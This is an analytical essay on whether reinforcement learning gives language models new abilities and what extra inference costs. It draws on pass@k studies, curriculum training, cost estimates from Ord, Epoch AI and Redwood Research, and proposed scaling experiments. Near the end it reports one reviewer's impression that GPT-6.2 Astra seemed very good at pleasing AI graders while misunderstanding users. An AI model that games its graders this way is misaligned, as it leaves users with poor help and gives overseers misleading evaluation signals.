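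Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. It kept rising through the release of GPT-5, so growth in the final training run can't be the only cause. But the steady rise doesn't show how much each input contributed. Reasoning training may have made up for slow growth in pretraining during 2025, and better pretraining may have been the main driver in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which is consistent with almost any split among the three.

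### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning can only bring out what a model already learned in pretraining, more of it will eventually stop helping. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning had this limit in the models they tested. They compared models trained with verifiable rewards to their base models, which had only been pretrained, and gave both many attempts at each problem.

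The measure, called pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Researchers can estimate it by taking $n$ answers, counting the $c$ correct ones, and calculating

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If 3 of 200 answers are correct, pass@10 is about 14%.

The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but worse with many. For example, suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance on another 20. Training raises the chance to 90% on 60 of the 80 and lowers it to zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves about 8 problems and the trained model about 54. With 50 attempts, the base model solves about 80 and the trained model 60. Training has made the model much more useful but reduced the number of problems it can ever solve.

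Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning the trained models used. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning.

One objection is that a base model with many attempts can get the right number by luck. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics contest researchers often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right answer 63% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied in June 2025 with a stricter measure, which counts an answer only if another model also judges the working correct. On that measure, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts.

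Others have argued that the training was too short or too narrow. In May 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for longer, on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

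A curriculum might do that by training the model on one part of a problem first. Suppose a problem has two parts, and a model has an independent 1% chance of getting each one right. It will solve the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so nearly all its groups of eight attempts will contain no success, and it will learn nothing from them. If it first practises the first part until it succeeds 90% of the time, its chance of solving the whole problem rises to 0.9%. About 7% of the groups will then contain a success, and it can start learning the second part.

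Whether the model has gained a "new ability" depends partly on how the term is defined. A language model normally gives every possible sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so a base model could in principle produce any proof if it had unlimited attempts. If a proof has a probability of one in $10^{30}$, no practical number of attempts is likely to produce it, but training that raises the probability to one in 100 makes it achievable. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says reinforcement learning has made such previously impractical tasks possible, including many in METR's tests of agents.

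Pachocki still describes the training as a way to elicit abilities that pretraining created. In *An Alien Mind*, he recalls that results in 2023 convinced OpenAI it could scale the training of reasoning models, "unlocking" their ability to form their own chains of thought. His view and Epoch AI's may be compatible, because a base model can already be able to produce each step of a long solution that it would never complete.

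More reinforcement learning would therefore probably help with long mathematical problems, where a program can reward each stage. It's harder to see how it would help with judging an unfamiliar objection to utilitarianism. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports that Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to sell specialised datasets, thinks most work is too dependent on context to grade automatically. He says GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at only about 30% of complex analyses in bioinformatics. The Cambridge researcher Adam Hunt likewise thinks models are becoming more specialised, though he puts his chance of being right at only about 40%.

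### What more attempts cost

If more training isn't enough, a developer can let a model work longer or make more attempts. Ord and Epoch AI disagree about whether this is an affordable way to answer open questions.

Ord compared two graphs of AIME scores that OpenAI published with its o1 model. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. Because the slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half as steep, he concluded that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. These scores give a factor of $10^{2 \times 60/33}$, or about 4,300, so the estimate is sensitive to rounding. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, that there were few data points, and that better algorithms can make the slope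 much steeper.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so users pay for the extra length every time. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* puts the cost of GPT-5 at about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. An attempt at a two-hour task therefore costs about $240, and if half of the attempts succeed, each success costs about $480, not counting the cost of checking the work.

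Epoch AI says the first system to do a task may be expensive, but the price then falls quickly, by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost, equivalent to the cost falling about fivefold per year. Small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real work, so the price of real work could be falling more slowly.

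Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questions whether costs are rising even for the newest models. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks cost more for both people and AI, so the relevant measure is the AI's cost as a share of the human cost. In a separate analysis, Redwood Research found that this share hadn't increased across successive leading models. Even when it limited spending to 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

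Ord's argument matters more for routine work than for open questions, because someone has to pay for routine work every day, while an open question only has to be answered once. OpenAI could spend millions of dollars running thousands of agents on Navier–Stokes, and if they solved it, the company would never need to pay for that again. Falling prices would still make more problems worth trying, since a search that costs $50 million now would cost $5–10 million in a year at Epoch AI's rate. But a thousand cheap essays on free will are useful only if someone can pick out the good ones.

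### Telling the claims apart

A developer could test whether present methods are enough by training several models the same way, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and giving them all the same further training in mathematics and code. Experts would then rate new critiques of philosophical arguments, and the developer would measure how closely each model's ratings matched theirs, as Cooper and colleagues did. Cooper and colleagues found that newer and larger models usually judged better, but companies had changed the models' size, data and methods at the same time.

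How the error falls as models grow would be more informative than whether it falls. Suppose four successively larger models have errors of 0.16, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09. Each drop is half the previous one, so the error is heading for 0.08 however large the models get. If the errors were instead 0.16, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.068, each would be three-quarters of the last, and there would be no sign of a limit. In the first case, developers would probably need new methods to get below 0.08. But if the experts disagreed with one another by about that much, no model could do much better.

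Cooper and colleagues' dataset is too small to distinguish these trends. The trends differ by only 0.022 after four models, and the margins of error are around 0.02. Reducing the margins to 0.005 would take about 16 times as many positions, or roughly 7,000.

Developers could also keep one pretrained model and add only reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. If the model's judgement of philosophical arguments kept improving, that would mean training on checkable questions carries over to conceptual ones, and the lack of an automatic reward for philosophy would matter much less. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If they're right, this wouldn't require larger pretraining runs, though it might require a great deal of compute for reinforcement learning.

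If a small model with a new method matched the largest models on open questions, that would be strong evidence against the claim that scale is necessary. The small model would have to learn without a large teacher, since otherwise the teacher's compute should count toward its total training compute.

OpenAI could run a cheaper test on its next models. Before training one with a loss of 0.70, the company could record how well it expects the model to judge new philosophical arguments. GPT-6.2 Astra already has a much lower loss than GPT-5.2, yet thezvi found that it solved extremely hard problems while struggling to understand what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, and later training may have caused the problem, since the model also seemed very good at pleasing AI graders. Testing the model before and after that training would show whether its judgement had been poor from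 the start.
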